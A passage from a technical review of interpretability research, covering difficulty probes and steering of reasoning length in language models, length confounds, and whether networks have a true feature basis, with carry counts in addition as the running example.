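They also applied the same probes, without retraining, to 500 MATH problems, computed the correlation within each of the seven subjects, and averaged the results. This time Qwen did best with 0.49, ahead of Llama with 0.43 and R1-Distill-Qwen with 0.22, so the Qwen probe does contain some information about difficulty within a subject. This may differ from the earlier result because MATH's subjects are broad, and a probe could still use narrower topics within a subject such as algebra. The MATH figures also don't control for entropy or prompt length.

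Lee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that affect the probe's prediction. In the last layer of Qwen, they found four heads whose output raised the predicted difficulty of hard problems and four whose output lowered it for easy ones. When they strengthened the first group and weakened the second, the average predicted difficulty of level-3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8. This was expected because they had chosen the heads by their effect on the same probe.

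They therefore repeated the test with new problems and a separately trained probe. The results for Qwen no longer supported the special role of these heads. An edit meant to lower the reading lowered it by 0.14, while the same edit on random heads lowered it by 0.37. An edit meant to raise the reading lowered it slightly. In R1-Distill-Qwen, both edits moved the reading in the intended direction, but the edit meant to raise it did so by only 0.38, compared with 0.83 when applied to other heads with equally strong activations.

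The effects on output length were also inconsistent. Compared with edits to control heads of equal strength, edits meant to raise perceived difficulty made Qwen write 36 more tokens, Llama 289 more and R1-Distill-Qwen 101 fewer. In an earlier experiment without such controls, the edit made Qwen write about 15% less on the easiest problems. The researchers suggest that it gives up early on problems that seem difficult. These heads clearly influence what the models write, but the direction of the effect varies, so the results are weak evidence for a shared difficulty signal that sets output length.

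### How length can reverse a result

Length is a particularly troublesome proxy for difficulty in reasoning models because they usually write more intermediate steps before answering harder problems. Anything that changes with length will therefore also correlate with difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues show that this confound can reverse the sign of a result.

One study sampled the activation vector at a given layer every ten tokens while the model wrote. The samples form a path through activation space. The path's directness is the distance from its first point to its last divided by its total length, so a straight path has a directness of 1. In six reasoning models solving Codeforces problems, directness had a median rank correlation of −0.73 with difficulty. Harder problems seemed to make the path less direct.

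But longer paths are less direct even if nothing else changes. In a random walk with $N$ steps of equal length, the typical distance from the start grows as $\sqrt{N}$, while the path length grows as $N$, so directness is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A walk of 100 steps has a directness of about 0.1, and one of 400 steps about 0.05. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted directness from the logarithm of the number of tokens and correlated the residuals with difficulty. The median correlation changed from −0.73 to +0.41.

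The correction also changed the comparison between models:

| Problems | Reasoning models, corrected | Ordinary chat models, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| MATH | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two kinds of model differ clearly only on programming. The number of tokens explains most or all of why reasoning models look less direct on hard programming problems in the raw correlations.

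The evidence for a positive correlation is weaker than the evidence against a negative one. The researchers tried four ways of correcting for length. Correcting with $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead of the logarithm gave nearly the same pattern across models (the two sets of results correlated at 0.96). Taking the logarithm of directness as well gave a pattern uncorrelated with the original (0.00), and comparing problems within bands of similar length gave a partly opposite one (−0.62). They report that the gap between reasoning and chat models on Codeforces appeared with all four methods, though its size varied.

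Controlling for length can also create a spurious correlation, as can controlling for any consequence of the target. Suppose that length depends on both a problem's difficulty and how much the model wanders, and that wandering makes the path less direct. If a hard problem and an easy one get equally long answers, the model probably wandered less on the hard one. Among answers of equal length, harder problems would then have more direct paths even if difficulty had no effect on directness. Some of the +0.41 could therefore come from controlling for length, but we don't know how much.

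Difficulty probes may have the same problem, because a direction that predicts how long the model will reason also predicts difficulty. Before fitting their probes, Gjølbye and colleagues removed whatever length could predict from both the activations and the difficulty scores. On Codeforces, the best probes during reasoning still reached an $R^2$ of 0.22 to 0.37 across the six reasoning models, while five simple prompt features, such as word count, gave about 0.04. So some information about difficulty remains after accounting for length.

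For mathematics, the prompt-feature baseline was about 0.08. The researchers report no such baseline for the logic puzzles, where it would matter most. Puzzles with more clauses are usually longer as well as harder, so a probe could do well by detecting only prompt length.

### Does the difficulty direction control reasoning length?

If a model uses an estimate of difficulty to decide how long to reason, changing that estimate should change the length of its reasoning. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in QwQ-32B and in the R1-Distill-Qwen models, which learned to reason from the written output of the larger model DeepSeek-R1.

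They first fitted a linear probe on MATH problems to predict, from the token that opens the model's reasoning, how many tokens the reasoning would take. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the actual counts on held-out problems. Then, in each layer, they subtracted the average activation on the easiest problems from the average on each of the four harder levels. The four vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99. Subtracting the same average from all four makes them more alike, but if the averages were unrelated, the similarity would still be only about 0.5. The vectors were also longer for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model used.

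For steering, they multiplied the average of the four vectors by a factor between −0.2 and +0.2 and added the result at every layer and token. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 8,964 reasoning tokens on programming tasks without steering, 1,905 at −0.2 and 10,233 at +0.2. When it had to predict a given program's output, the averages were 1,626, 281 and 4,688, in the same order. Subtracting the vector made the token that ends the reasoning more likely, which explains the shorter reasoning.

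Most of the other models behaved similarly, but the 14-billion-parameter version wrote less on the same programming tasks when steered in either direction. Its output fell from 7,299 tokens without steering to 6,733 at −0.2 and 6,494 at +0.2.

Sheng and colleagues report no comparison with random directions. A random direction would be as likely to lengthen the reasoning as to shorten it, so the agreement among most models is some evidence that the direction matters. But the strongest push may also have damaged the reasoning in ways unrelated to planning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 34% to 6% at −0.2.

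Gjølbye and colleagues got the opposite result with the same 7-billion-parameter model, also on programming problems. They pushed the activations along a difficulty probe's direction by up to three standard deviations either way and compared this with a random direction and one perpendicular to the probe's. The average length stayed within 5% for all three, ranging from 38,338 to 40,386 tokens for the probe's direction and from 38,197 to 41,226 for the other two. Their main interest was directness, and its corrected correlation with difficulty didn't change consistently either.

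Lugoloobi and Russell also steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Steering towards "easy" shortened answers, as in Sheng and colleagues' experiments, but it improved accuracy. Without steering, this model sometimes repeated the same word until it reached the token limit, and steering towards "easy" seems to have prevented that. Fewer such failures could explain both the shorter answers and the higher accuracy, whatever the direction represents. They steered only this model and had no random control.

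The three experiments differ in nearly every choice that could matter:

| | Sheng and colleagues | Gjølbye and colleagues | Lugoloobi and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models steered | Several reasoning models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| Source of direction | Average difference between hard and easy problems | Probe for difficulty, after removing length | Probe for human difficulty |
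| Where they found it | First reasoning token | Best layer and position during the reasoning | End of the prompt |
| Where they applied it | Every layer and token | One layer, every reasoning token | During generation |
| Largest push | 0.2 times the average difference, at each layer | 3 standard deviations | Coefficient of 3 |
| Random control | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| Effect on length | Large in most models | None detected | Longer towards "hard", shorter towards "easy" |

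### Do the results contradict each other?

Sheng and colleagues and Gjølbye and colleagues both steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on programming problems, so the choice of model can't explain their disagreement. The most important difference is probably what their directions contain. Hard MATH problems get longer reasoning, so the difference between the hard and easy averages includes anything that precedes long reasoning. Gjølbye and colleagues removed the part of the data that length could predict before fitting their direction. If the model has a signal for planned length, this probably removed much of it.

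They also shifted the activations along the probe's direction, which can differ from the direction in which activations normally vary, as we saw with erasure. Using the difference between average activations is less prone to this problem.

The interventions also differed greatly in strength. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 28 layers, and vectors added at successive layers can accumulate in the residual stream. If the vector were the same in every layer, adding 0.2 of it 28 times would total 5.6 times the usual difference between hard and easy problems. The vectors vary between layers, so this is only a rough estimate, but the total change could still be much larger than any that occurs naturally.

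At half the maximum strength, Sheng and colleagues' steering changed the average length on programming tasks by only 7%, lowering it at −0.1 and raising it at +0.1. Gjølbye and colleagues' measurements varied by several percent even with the control directions, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size from steering at a single layer.

They state a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, but every average token count in the steering experiment is above 38,000. They may have used a higher limit for this experiment or counted tokens differently. If many answers did reach a limit, steering towards longer reasoning couldn't have had much effect, though steering towards shorter reasoning still could have.

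The measurements don't contradict each other. A strong push along a direction that mixes difficulty with length changed the length, and a weaker push along a direction without the length component had no detectable effect. The interpretations are harder to reconcile. Sheng and colleagues conclude that models plan their reasoning length through such a direction, while Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that their results are inconsistent with a causal role for the decodable difficulty direction.

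Both conclusions go beyond the evidence. The vector that Sheng and colleagues found can change the length, but without controls at normal steering strengths, we can't tell whether the model uses it for planning. Gjølbye and colleagues' null result covers only one direction at one layer of one model. They also erased all linearly decodable difficulty from saved activations, and the link between difficulty and directness remained. But on programming problems, this meant removing only three directions from a 3,584-dimensional space. Directness depends on distances in the whole space, so it would have changed little unless the path ran mostly along those directions. Because the researchers edited saved activations, the test also couldn't show how the model would behave without the information.

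A direct comparison would test both directions on the same problems in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at one layer and at all layers, with a token limit that few answers reach. All pushes, including those along random directions, should be the same size relative to how much the activations normally vary. If only the direction that includes length changes the reasoning length, the effect is due more to planned length than to difficulty. To confirm this, we could build one direction from problems of equal difficulty but different reasoning length, and another from problems of different difficulty but equal reasoning length.

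Evidence from training is more indirect. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted new probes to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at every step while reinforcement learning improved its mathematics. After they removed a linear trend over time, steps with a better probe for human difficulty also had higher test accuracy. The probe for model-based difficulty showed the opposite pattern.

They suggest that better difficulty representations may matter for mathematical reasoning. But accuracy rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67, so it didn't follow a straight line. If the probe's score rose and levelled off at about the same time as accuracy, the two would remain correlated after the correction even if neither affected the other. The experiment also covers only one training run of this model.

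### A readable error signal in addition

*Vanilla Steering for LLM Arithmetic*, an undated web page, describes an informal experiment on five-digit addition with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model that got about 87% of the problems wrong. A linear probe on the layer 4 activations at the equals sign separated the problems the model would get right from those it would get wrong, with a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Of the five targets, this probe predicted the model's own success.

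The experimenter then tried to correct the answers by steering. Adding the average difference between right and wrong cases at a single step changed at most 1.2% of the answers. Adding a related direction at every step changed 5.8%, or 9.8% when the experimenter adjusted the strength. But in the last layer, adding the direction that makes the correct digit more likely fixed every answer at the highest strength. According to the page, the model contains a readable signal of difficulty that can't be used to control its output.

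The perfect score may mean very little, because the page doesn't give the number of problems or indicate that the experimenter tested the probe on new ones. Each activation vector has 896 numbers, so a linear classifier can perfectly separate up to 897 of them, however we label them, unless the points are arranged in a special way. Without such an arrangement, an AUROC of 1.0 would be guaranteed if the experimenter used 897 or fewer problems and tested the probe on its own training data.

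The steering results also don't show whether the model uses the signal. A single direction for "this answer will be wrong" doesn't specify the correct digit, so we wouldn't expect steering against it to produce that digit. It might instead raise the model's confidence, which the experiment didn't measure. The method that always worked needs the correct answer in advance and makes the model write it, so its success isn't evidence about difficulty.

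Five-digit additions would still be a good setting for a more careful version, because we can calculate the longest carry chain, the digit sum and $K$ for every problem. We could fit the error probe on one set of problems and test whether it predicts errors in another set among problems that match on all three measures. If it does, it must depend on something other than these three. If it doesn't, the model's supposed signal of its own failure may just be a measure of carrying.

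## Is there a true feature basis?

A feature basis is a list of features that fully describes the activations at a layer, and there is always more than one such list. When we ask whether a probe detects a real feature or a proxy, we assume that one basis is the right one. We therefore need a reason to prefer one basis before we can call carry bits real and the carry count $K$ derived, or the reverse.

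### The same information in other coordinates

Suppose a layer stores the two carry bits of a two-column addition, $c_1$ for the units and $c_2$ for the tens, along two directions. We can describe the same layer by the total $K = c_1 + c_2$ and the difference $D = c_1 - c_2$. This loses nothing, because $c_1 = (K + D)/2$ and $c_2 = (K - D)/2$. Any weighted sum of the bits is also a weighted sum of the total and the difference:

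$$w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{2}\,K + \frac{w_1 - w_2}{2}\,D$$

A linear regression therefore fits any target equally well in both descriptions. The probe for $K$ is the sum of the probes for the bits, but the probe for $c_1$ is also half the sum of the probes for $K$ and $D$. So we could equally say that the network stores a total and a difference, and that the bits are derived from them.

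The next layer's weights don't rule this out either. If $A$ is any invertible matrix and $W$ contains the weights that read the activations $h$, then

$$W h = (W A^{-1})(A h)$$

so a network with rewritten activations and correspondingly rewritten weights computes exactly the same thing. This freedom ends at units that set negative values to zero, because they treat each coordinate separately. Researchers once hoped that such units would be the natural features. But many of them respond to several unrelated concepts, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, point out.

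### Sparsity, simplicity and independence

One way to break the tie is to prefer the description with the fewest features active at a time, and another is to prefer the one that leaves later layers the simplest computation. The table compares three descriptions of the two carry bits, again with all digits equally likely. The third has a separate feature for each pattern of carries: only the units, only the tens, or both. A connection means that a later unit has to read that feature.

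| | Two carry bits | Total and difference | One feature per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of nonzero features | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Connections needed to write the answer | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Connections needed to read $K$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Representing carries as patterns is sparser than representing them as separate bits, and the gap grows with the number of columns. With ten columns, at most one of the 1,023 patterns that contain a carry is active at a time, whereas an average of 4.94 carry bits are active. With two columns, the pattern "both columns carry" is the same as $K = 2$, so a method that looks for sparse features could find a feature for $K = 2$ in a network that stores only the two separate bits.

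The carry bits are the simplest choice of features if later layers use them to write the answer. If we instead described ten columns by the carry count $K$ and the nine differences between neighbouring bits, every carry would depend on all ten features, and writing the answer would take 100 connections instead of ten. But if later layers only used the carries to set the model's confidence, $K$ would be the simplest choice.

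A third criterion is statistical independence. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into two independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Suppose a network stores the two carry bits equally strongly along perpendicular directions. The mutual information between the bits is then only 0.007 bits, compared with 0.99 bits between their total and their difference. By this standard, the carry bits are clearly the better description.

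But those two figures come from the arithmetic of random digits. We could calculate them without looking at a network, and they would change if we chose the problems differently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and don't involve interventions.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of vocabulary

Linear readability can still favour one description when the alternatives are not weighted sums of each other. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty, and the representation looked nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board when pieces were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

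The difference comes from a multiplication. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a black piece and $-1$ for a white one, and let $p$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. Then

$$m = s\,p$$

is $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs". Suppose a layer stores only $m$, and black is to move in half of the positions, whatever the colour of the piece. The correlation between $m$ and $s$ is then zero. A linear probe for colour fails completely, even though the layer and the player to move together determine the colour of every piece.

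"Mine" and "theirs" also suit the task better. A legal move has to trap a line of the opponent's pieces, and this rule is the same for both players, so the model can use the same weights for both. In this case, the linear probes find the same features that the simplest algorithm would use.

For carries, this means that a failed linear probe may only show that we probed for the wrong variables. But the carry bits and their total are weighted sums of one another, so a result like the one from Othello-GPT can't show which are the true features.

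### Combinations with no obvious use

An experiment on LLaMA-2-13B suggests that networks make even useless combinations of features linearly readable, so readability alone may not be a sign of a real feature. The experiment used statements like "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar", with "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the others. Linear probes on layer 14 could detect whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect the XOR of the two, which is true when exactly one of them is true, with nearly perfect accuracy, though it is hard to see why a language model would need this combination.

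XOR is not a weighted sum of its inputs. For two yes-or-no features $a$ and $b$ with values 0 and 1,

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$$

and the product $ab$ has to come from somewhere in the network. The XOR of the two carry bits of a two-column addition is true exactly when $K = 1$. If XORs of arbitrary features are readable, a classifier that recognizes $K = 1$ may be reading an accidental by-product. This is also why the test for a carry count proposed earlier needs its intervention. Information about $K$ beyond the carry bits wouldn't show that the network has any use for it.

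The experimenter also found the result puzzling, because readable XORs should make probes generalize badly. Suppose we train a probe for $a$ only on inputs where $b$ is false. On these inputs, $a$ and $a \oplus b$ are identical. If the activations contain $a$ with strength $\alpha$ and $a \oplus b$ with strength $\beta$, along perpendicular directions, the probe will learn to use both. When $b$ is true, $a \oplus b$ is the opposite of $a$, so the gap between the probe's scores for true and false cases of $a$ changes from $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$ to $\alpha^2 - \beta^2$. If the strengths are equal, the gap is zero. A probe for the units carry, trained only on additions without a carry out of the tens, would then do no better than guessing on additions that have one.

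In practice, probes often generalize much better than this. A probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, though transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was worse. The simplest explanation is that the network represents XORs more weakly than the features they combine. If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, the gap shrinks to 60% of its original size, but the probe still gets the right answer as long as the noise is small. The activations fit this explanation. When directions are ranked by how much the activations vary along them, the presence of "not" showed up along the first and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR only became visible from the sixth onwards.

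The XORs could be readable for several reasons. The network may compute each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, for example because both use the same attention heads. It may also compute many combinations early on because the information that determines which ones later layers will need isn't available yet. Chance is less likely, because the experimenter ran the same probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that the effect didn't come from the architecture alone. But this comparison is imperfect, since a shuffled network also represents the original features badly.

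The effect may not be universal. One attempt to replicate it on another model used "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews as the two features. Probes for the separate features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%. If all four combinations are equally common, a probe can reach 75% even if the model doesn't represent the XOR, because "at least one is true" matches the XOR in three of the four.

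The network can't make every combination of features linearly readable. A theorem by Forster implies that making all XORs of $n$ independent features linearly readable, including XORs of three or more features, requires at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120, which is enough for at most 24 features. Training must somehow determine which combinations are readable, but some of those may serve no purpose.

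### A count on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a count that a language model does need. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens. A linear probe after the first layer predicted this number with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line along the probe's direction, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A weighted sum of coordinates can rise steadily along a curve, so a high $R^2$ can't distinguish a curve from a straight line. Probe accuracy is even less informative for a count with only three values, like $K$ in two-column additions. A linear probe can read such a count perfectly from any three points that aren't on a line, since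 some weighted sum always gives them the values 0, 1 and 2.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve works better than a straight line. Representing 150 distinguishable counts on a straight line would require either very large activations or very small steps between counts. A curve also lets the network compare two counts by rotation. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond strongly near the end of a line of text. If the count and width were each represented by a single number, the comparison would amount to multiplying them, and the product would keep growing as the count increased.

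The researchers also found ten separate features that describe the same curve. Each is active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate the position between them. The ten features reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks.

To show that the model uses the count, they first removed the subspace containing the curve. This noticeably hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Removing random subspaces of the same size did not have this effect. They then changed the model's internal count on a text with lines of at most 50 characters. The current line had 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break. At the last two tokens and in three early layers, they replaced the average activation for the true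 count with the average for another count. Making this replacement within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

These interventions support both descriptions equally, because the ten features and the curve occupy the same subspace. Gurnee and colleagues regard them as two views of one object. They prefer the curve here because it is simpler, whereas describing the computation as interactions between many separate features imposes what they call a "complexity tax". But they found the curve only after learning what to look for from a method that finds separate features. At first they used linear regression probes and activation swaps, and made little progress. They later realized they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. A researcher who starts with a probe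 for $K$ could make the same mistake.

Engels and colleagues found circles for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. To test whether models use the weekday circle to calculate, they took prompts like "Two days from Monday is", set the point on the circle to another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as swapping the entire activation. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so having the circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

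### Do sparse autoencoders find the true features?

Choosing the vocabulary ourselves, as in Othello-GPT, is risky, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find one instead. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call such a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller parts).

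To test for completeness, they trained autoencoders of eight sizes, from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. A latent that improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions must have added something it lacked. When they moved latents from the second-smallest autoencoder into the smallest, those that didn't closely resemble any existing latent usually improved the reconstructions. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing similar.

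To test atomicity, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a large dictionary. It represented each latent as a combination of about four simpler parts. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Given a description of a latent's parts, a language model identified the right latent among five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

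Larger dictionaries are more complete, but they also contain more combinations because, as with carry patterns, combinations reduce the number of active latents. A dictionary with three colours and three shapes needs two active latents for a blue square, while one with all nine combinations needs only one. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, but they studied only two fairly small models and are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

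The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so "Einstein" may be more than a sum of general properties. Even if it were exactly such a sum, the network could still use that particular combination as a unit, for example if a later layer reads it to retrieve facts about relativity.

The line-break study had a more encouraging result. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, which Gurnee and colleagues call "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line anchors the ranges. Some splitting still occurred, as three latents covered about the same range of counts but responded differently depending on line width.

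Engels and colleagues report another kind of stability, across layers. For Mistral's weekday problems, they located the circle in layer 8 in two ways, by fitting a probe directly and by using a group of autoencoder latents. In layer 6, the direct probe's circle had no effect on the answer, whereas the autoencoder's circle worked about as well as it had in layer 8. They suggest that the autoencoder may have found "more 'true' (or at least more robust)" features. Stability across layers is better evidence for a feature than a high score in one layer, though this result comes from one task in one model.

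### Features that do not form a basis

So far we have assumed that the right features, whatever they are, add up to the activations. A thought experiment about animals questions this. Imagine a model with features for 1,000 animals, all of them in a space of 50 dimensions, where the dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. We can write the activation vector as a sum over animals or as a sum over attributes:

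$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} x_i f_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad h = \sum_{j=1}^{50} z_j g_j$$

Some later circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the furriness direction to compute whether an animal might cause an allergy. Both sets of features matter to the computation, but we can't include both in one sum, because the total would be $2h$. Halving all the values would fix the total, but they would no longer be the values that the circuits read.

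The whole network doesn't become simple whether we choose the animals or the attributes as our basis. The circuit for furriness has small connections to hundreds of animals in the first case, and the circuit for elephants connects to all fifty attributes in the second.

One objection is that only the attributes are real units, since an elephant is just a fixed combination of them. On this view, the model couldn't separate being an elephant from having an elephant's usual attributes, as it could with a true elephant feature. The reply is that some combinations are still special because particular circuits read them, and a list of attributes wouldn't tell us which ones. An alternative is to start from the weights, break the computation into simple circuits, and define the features as whatever these circuits read and write.

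Suppose a layer stores the two carry bits, a separate circuit reads each bit to write a digit, and a third circuit reads their sum, $K$, to set the model's confidence. All three quantities are features in the sense that later computation reads them, but they span only two dimensions. The network uses $K$, but its activations encode $K$ only through the two bits.

The four claims about tracking $K$ therefore don't always depend on the ones before them, because the network can use the count without encoding it separately. We can't detect such a count by looking for a leftover direction in the activations. We would have to find the weights that read the two bits equally, or swap whole activation vectors between problems with the same $K$ but different carries, as described earlier.

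### One task, several programs

Descriptions that contain different information are easier to tell apart. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to read a number of tokens and then produce the same number of responses. One program for this task keeps a single count that goes up as the network reads and down as it responds. Another counts tokens and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

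Suppose a network has read five tokens and responded twice, and we take activations from another run in which it has read nine tokens and responded six times. In both runs, three responses remain. If the network stores only the difference between the two counts, swapping in the value from the other run changes nothing. If it stores the counts separately, we can swap just the token count, and the network should respond seven more times (nine minus two).

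A successful swap of the first count alone would rule out the program with a single count. A successful swap of the difference would still be consistent with the program with two counts, because two counts also determine their difference. The same reasoning applies to addition, where changing the units carry without changing the tens carry would show that the network stores more than $K$.

Using alignment search, Grant and colleagues found a single count that goes up and down in recurrent networks, which compress all their input so far into one vector. Transformers that did the task equally well instead recomputed the remaining number from the earlier tokens at every step. So two networks can give the same answers using different features, and finding a carry count in one model is weak evidence that a model with a different architecture has one.

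Some ambiguity remains within each network. Grant and colleagues note that infinitely many programs are causally equivalent to the ones they tested, such as a program that adds 1 to the count and immediately subtracts it again at every step. They don't try to distinguish between these programs, and no swap of the variables they define could do so. Allowing more flexible alignments makes the ambiguity much worse, as we saw with Sutter and colleagues' proof.

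### Does the network represent the carry count?

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in explaining what makes a state of a brain or machine represent something. A long tradition of theories starts from information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that such theories explain why probes are relevant to mental representation, using Othello-GPT as its example. But carrying information is a weak requirement on its own. On Dretske's version, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true, so the state could never be wrong.

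Harding (2023) therefore proposes three criteria for language models. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Applied to $K$, they give different results for different tasks:

| Criterion | Writing the sum | Deciding how long to reason |
|---|---|---|
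| Information | Met wherever $K$ is decodable | Met wherever $K$ is decodable |
| Use | Not needed for column addition, and not shown | Plausible, but not tested |
| Misrepresentation | Not shown | Not tested |

A wrong probe reading isn't enough to meet the third criterion, because the error may come from the probe rather than the model, as in the login experiment. To show that a model misrepresents $K$, we would need a one-carry problem for which several probes all indicate three carries and the model behaves as it normally does with three, for instance by reasoning for longer.

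We would also have to decide what the state represents. Suppose a model loses the units carry in 47 + 85 and answers 122, and its activations indicate one carry. This is wrong if they represent the number of carries the problem requires, since $K = 2$, but right if they represent the number the model has made. We could decide between these readings only by looking at how later layers use the state. For example, if the state helps the model check its answer, it would have to represent the carries the problem requires.

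The line-break count comes much closer to meeting all three criteria. It can be decoded, and changing it changes where the model breaks the line. There may also be cases of misrepresentation. Gurnee and colleagues disrupted the model's prediction of a line break by inserting "@@" into the text about aluminum. In code diffs, "@@" marks a place where a new count might start, and the attention heads involved in counting attended to it as well as to the last line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. One possible interpretation they offer is that the model misapplied a pattern learned from code. To confirm that the count itself was wrong, we would need to see the position on the curve shift along with the prediction.

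*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts much of Harding's account but raises two objections, one of which is that making every verdict relative to a task sacrifices too much generality, since we usually want to know what a system represents across many tasks. For $K$, however, separate verdicts for each task seem useful. A model could write the sum without using the count but still use it to determine whether to check the answer, and a single verdict would hide this difference.

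It also rejects the third criterion, the possibility of error. Harding includes this criterion because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The objection is that neither explains anything by itself, so the criterion doesn't belong in a test for representation. Even if this is right, looking for errors is still useful, because only wrong answers can separate the true count from the digit-sum readout.

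### Real features or useful descriptions?

A realist about features holds that a network has its own variables and that research should find them. Engels and colleagues take this view when they write that turning networks into formally verifiable programs will require the "ground truth" variables of language models. Interventions give the realist some support. If we swapped activations between 555 + 555 and 999 + 001, a network that tracks the longest carry chain would react differently from one that tracks $K$, however we described them. Othello-GPT also shows that some vocabularies fit a network much better than others.

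On the other view, a feature basis is good or bad only for a purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) apply this idea to evaluation in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They returned to the task in which GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John, and computed features from known attributes of each sentence, such as which name is the correct answer. They then judged autoencoders by how well their latents allowed similar control over the model, whether or not the latents matched those features. Some autoencoders trained on these sentences allowed edits about as effective as those made with the computed features.

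The researchers found the choice of attributes to be crucial, since many sets describe the activations poorly. One richer set worked, but it approximated the original features through something like a change of variables. A realist could take this as a sign that there was one structure to find. Someone who thinks that features are relative to a purpose could point out that the researchers had two working descriptions and chose the more convenient one.

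In the case of carry count, people on both sides can agree that a probe has found a proxy if it tracks the digit sum or the longest chain, because those quantities differ from $K$ on some problems and an experiment can tell them apart. They can also agree on whether a later circuit reads the two carry bits with equal weight. They may still disagree about whether to call that circuit's input a count or a sum of two bits. A realist may say that the network really represents one of these, but no probe or intervention could distinguish the two.
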